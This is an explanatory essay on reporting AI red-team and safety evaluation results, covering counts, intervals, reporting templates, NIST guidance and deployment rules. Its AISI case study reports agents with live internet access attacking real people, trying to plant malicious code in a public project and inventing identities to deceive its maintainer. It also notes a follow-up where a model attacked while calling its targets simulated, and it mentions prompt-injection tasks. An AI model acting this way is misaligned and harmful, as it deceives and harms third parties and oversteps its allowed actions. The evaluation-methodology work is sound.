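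Evaluators should report counts before percentages. Readers can see from "three of 10 runs" that the test was small, while "30%" could come from 10 runs or 10,000. To give a count, the evaluator also has to name the unit, which can be a task, a run, a response or a whole campaign. In a preliminary review of nine public documents from leading AI developers, Kaur found only one result that gave an exact numerator and denominator for a rate of harmful behavior. None of the nine documents gave the information about related prompts that readers would need to interpret such a rate.

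Finally, the evaluator should state the claim that the results support instead of leaving readers to work it out. Kaur's "claims ladder" provides such claims for tests without failures. Suppose a system passes 520 independent prompts. If the concern is that the harm rate is 1% rather than 0.5%, the developer may claim that the result cuts the odds of the higher rate at least tenfold. If the concern is one harmful response in 10,000, the developer may claim only an upper bound of one in 174. Kaur thinks the developer should state that bound rather than report that the test produced no harmful outputs.

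Even the bound of one in 174 is too broad a claim for a hand-picked suite, because it assumes the prompts are independent draws from a wider set. The evaluator can still state which tasks the system passed and how many times.

### What Kaur's template and the NIST draft add

Kaur also proposes a reporting template with 22 fields, which a developer would fill in for each model and category of harm before using a clean red-team result to argue that the model is safe. Several of the fields belong in both tables:

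- the category of harm and the threat model behind it
- the unit of a trial
- the exact number of trials and of failures, counted in that unit
- the number of responses per prompt
- the correlation between related prompts.

A row in the threat-suite table that shows no failures should also report the testing procedure's success rates against a system known to be unsafe and against an acceptable one, because these rates determine how much evidence the result provides. The template's field for held-out attack families would help readers judge the second row of the office agent's table.

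The template has no field for how people chose the prompts or whether the developer had seen them, so the threat-suite table adds fields for both. Kaur writes that filling in the template mostly means reporting what laboratories already know. Laboratories clearly know the counts and units, but many would probably need new runs to measure success against a known unsafe system and to test reworded prompts.

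Official guidance partly covers this topic. In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft of AI 800-2, which describes voluntary practices for testing language models with automated benchmarks. NIST separates benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy in a different document, AI 800-3. The comment period for AI 800-2 closed on March 31, but NIST appears not to have published a final version. In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) still linked to the initial draft.

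Researchers at Princeton University describe the draft's reporting practices in their *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026). The draft separates random variation between a model's responses from variation due to the choice of test items. This distinction is why the two tables need different intervals. The draft also recommends that evaluators qualify their claims and suggests that they consider reporting results for individual items as well as totals. It describes releasing transcripts as an emerging practice.

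Evaluators can apply all of this to a threat suite, but the draft covers automated benchmarks, and NIST expects to write separate guidelines for other types of evaluation. The International Network's document leaves out red-team testing and the interpretation of results, so it doesn't help with wording a threat-suite result either.

### Rewriting a result from 122 runs

In August 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that agents in one of its cyber evaluations had targeted real people and organizations outside the test. It found 19 such actions in 10 of the evaluation's 122 runs. In the most serious case, according to Business Standard's *AISI Finds Claude, GPT-5.6 Sol Took Unsanctioned Action in AI Test*, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to win over its maintainer. A human reviewer rejected the code.

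A careless summary would be "AI agents misbehave 8 percent of the time." The arithmetic is right, since 10 of 122 is 8.2%. The opening sentence of CPO Magazine's *AI Agents Turn to Hacking and Deception in AISI Security Tests* is more careful because it names the institute and refers to runs, but it also leads with a rate ("about 1 out of 12 runs") and omits the number of models and the state of their safeguards.

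The conditions were unusual. The agents had live internet access while they tried to solve hacking challenges, and AISI had switched off the models' cyber classifiers, which are safeguards against misuse. An agent that sorts email with its safeguards on works under very different conditions.

The 8% also depends on how many runs each model got. Business Standard reports that AISI tested seven models, and that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. AlgeriaTech, a news site, reports 43 runs for Mythos 5 and 35 for Sol. If those counts are right, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action in 8 or 9 of its 43 runs (19% or 21%), Sol in 1 or 2 of its 35 (3% or 6%), and the other five models in none of their 44. Giving all seven models equal weight would lower the average from 8.2% to about 3.5%.

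The result isn't a fair estimate even for AISI's own cyber evaluations, because these runs were again selected on outcome. AISI investigated them because its security team had noticed unusual data transfers, so the 122 leave out evaluations that raised no alarm.

There is also no good way to calculate a confidence interval. The Wilson formula gives 4.5% to 14.4%, but it assumes independent runs with the same failure probability. These runs involved seven models, and one agent left account credentials that agents in later runs found and reused.

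A correct version is longer:

From July 25 to 28, 2026, AISI made 122 attempts at two cyber challenges using seven models, with live internet access and cyber classifiers off. In 10 of the attempts, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organizations. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The result shows that both models can act this way under these conditions, but it doesn't measure how often agents do so in ordinary use.

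Even the number of challenges needs checking, because AISI's summary describes one challenge, while its technical report, quoted in Willison (2026), counts attempts on two. Business Standard describes an existing test network and a newly built one, which is consistent with the technical report.

In a follow-up, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) placed Mythos 5 in simulated copies of the original evaluation. The model often attacked again, and it often stated in its reasoning, without good grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of a simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it answered, when the researchers asked it directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other developers.

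These replications strengthen the evidence that the failure can happen, but 8% still isn't an estimate of how often it happens in ordinary use. They also suggest recording in the conditions column whether the targets were real and whether the agent treated them as real in its reasoning. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend counting such behavior as important evidence of a failure even when the model describes the situation as simulated in its reasoning.

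### Reporting practice in system cards and papers

OpenAI's October 2025 post separates the two kinds of result fairly well. It estimates how common sensitive conversations are in real use, and it reports results on hard cases with a warning that their error rates are "not representative of average production traffic." OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* and the later system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking give the same warning.

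The post also contains enough information to compare progress on the hard cases with OpenAI's estimates of progress in real use:

| Type of conversation | Failure rate on hard cases, previous and updated model | Reduction on hard cases | Estimated reduction in production traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 73% and 8% | 89% | 65% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 23% and 9% | 61% | 65% |
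| Emotional reliance on AI | 50% and 3% | 94% | about 80% |

The hard cases overstated the improvement in two of the three areas and slightly understated it in the other. A reader with only the hard-case results couldn't have corrected for this, because the error varied in direction.

However, the production figures are too incomplete for a population table. OpenAI gives the relative reduction in bad responses but not how common they were before or after the update. It also gives no sampling frame, number of conversations or interval for these figures. It warns that its estimates of rare conversations could change materially as its methods improve, and that some conversations fall into more than one category, so readers shouldn't add the categories together.

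Scoring is another source of uncertainty. When mental health experts rated the same responses, they agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time. A sampling interval would not include this disagreement, so a report should state it next to the estimate.

AISI's *International joint testing exercise* describes a test of whether agents leak sensitive information or assist with fraud, run jointly by national institutes and led by Singapore's. The test used about 1,500 tasks in nine languages. The full report, *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), lists the sources of the English tasks, which total 158, with 79 for each risk. Nine language versions of 158 tasks make 1,422, so most of the 1,500 seem to be translations. For a claim about new tasks, each task and its translations form one family, and the number of families is much closer to 158 than to 1,500.

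The full report says that the institutes selected tasks from public benchmarks according to the two risks, rewrote some chat questions as instructions to act, and added ten new tasks from Kenya. The summary calls the findings indicative and says the exercise was mainly about testing methods. Both statements discourage readers from treating the exercise's pass rates as rates in deployment.

The pass rate doesn't show how often an agent acted harmfully, because some failures were not harmful. When an attacker hid an instruction in a file, the agent failed if it obeyed the instruction, but also if it refused the user's harmless request. In tasks with unclear instructions, an agent could fail because it didn't manage to use its tools. The highest pass rate in any language was about 57% for one model and 35% for the other, but it would be wrong to report that the first model "acted harmfully in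 43% of tasks". Separate counts for each type of failure would prevent this mistake.

Two papers from 2026 show how to report small tests without claiming too much. *PocketAgents* (Barbieri, Ferraz and Pereira Júnior, 2026) tested AI agents that defend a company network. It ran one simulated attack three times against each combination of two types of defensive agent and three language models. The defense contained the attack in 13 of the 18 runs. Results for individual combinations ranged from zero of three to three of three.

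Barbieri and colleagues write that the counts describe how this one attack varies between runs, not a distribution of attacks, and don't support confidence intervals. They could have given an interval for further runs of one combination, but three successes in three runs give a Wilson interval of 44% to 100%, which is so wide that omitting it loses little. They also report that they attempted 36 runs and excluded 18 because the model provider rejected the request before the agent could start, so readers can see that the exclusions didn't depend on the agents' performance.

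In *ADF-EA*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested a system that checks the actions of agents that control physical devices. In one study, the system completed all 14 test conditions it was supposed to complete. In another, it made all three necessary repairs in a simulated household, and in a third, it preserved all 50 permitted completions across five kinds of agent software. Li and colleagues report each count with its own study. The studies used different tasks and definitions of success, so pooling the counts into 67 successes in 67 attempts would give an upper bound on the failure rate (4.4% by the exact formula) that doesn't apply to any of them.

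### When a decision-maker wants one number

Managers deciding whether to deploy the agent, and regulators deciding whether to allow it, might object that two tables leave the hardest part to them. A single score would be easier to use and to defend.

The most sensible single score is the expected loss, which multiplies the frequency of each kind of failure by its cost. It can combine both tables only if someone knows how often each attack occurs. In the earlier example of day-long test campaigns, the company could expect from 1.5 to 150 successful attacks a year. If each success costs $20,000, the expected yearly loss is between $30,000 and $3 million. If the company gains $5 million a year from the agent, it can accept any loss in that range. If it gains $500,000, the decision depends on how often attacks occur, which nobody has measured, and a single figure would hide this.

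A decision requires a rule, but the rule can use more than one number. For the office agent, the company might require an upper limit of no more than 1% on the population rate and no unresolved failures on a list of severe threats. The agent meets the first condition, with an upper limit of 0.65%, but fails the second if password theft is on the list. The developer could then retrain the agent or remove its access to passwords, and the evaluator would repeat the test with that change in place.

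The Princeton researchers point out that industries such as aviation and nuclear power also measure several aspects of reliability separately. An average failure rate doesn't measure how severe the failures are, and a system that rarely fails but causes a catastrophe when it does may be less acceptable than one that fails more often but harmlessly.

This kind of rule can require a lot of testing. Lowering the ceiling on the population rate from 1% to 0.1% raises the minimum sample about tenfold, to 2,995 clean tasks. For the threat list, if the evaluator wants 29 clean runs of each task, enough to rule out a 10% failure probability, 20 threats with one task each take 580 runs.

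With that many runs, requiring zero failures would block almost every agent. An agent that fails only 0.5% of the time on each threat has about a 95% chance of failing at least once in the 580 runs. So the company has to decide in advance what counts as resolved. It might tolerate a failure probability of up to 5% on some threats but insist on removing the agent's access to the most sensitive data.

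The rule can also block an agent that would make customers safer. If the employees who now do the same work leak passwords more often than the agent would, rejecting the agent because of one unresolved attack leaves customers worse off. The company could allow exceptions for such cases, but each exception makes the rule easier to evade.

A harder problem is that the rule rewards developers for testing fewer threats. A developer who tests three severe threats is more likely to pass than one who tests 300, even if their agents are equally safe. Kaur recommends publishing the harm categories, sampling plan and decision criteria before the deployment decision, and having independent evaluators assess whether the test design is good enough for the claim. These steps make it harder to shorten the list of threats after a bad result, but a developer could still propose a short list at the start.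 An outside body could write the list instead, though it would usually know less than the developer about where the agent is weak.
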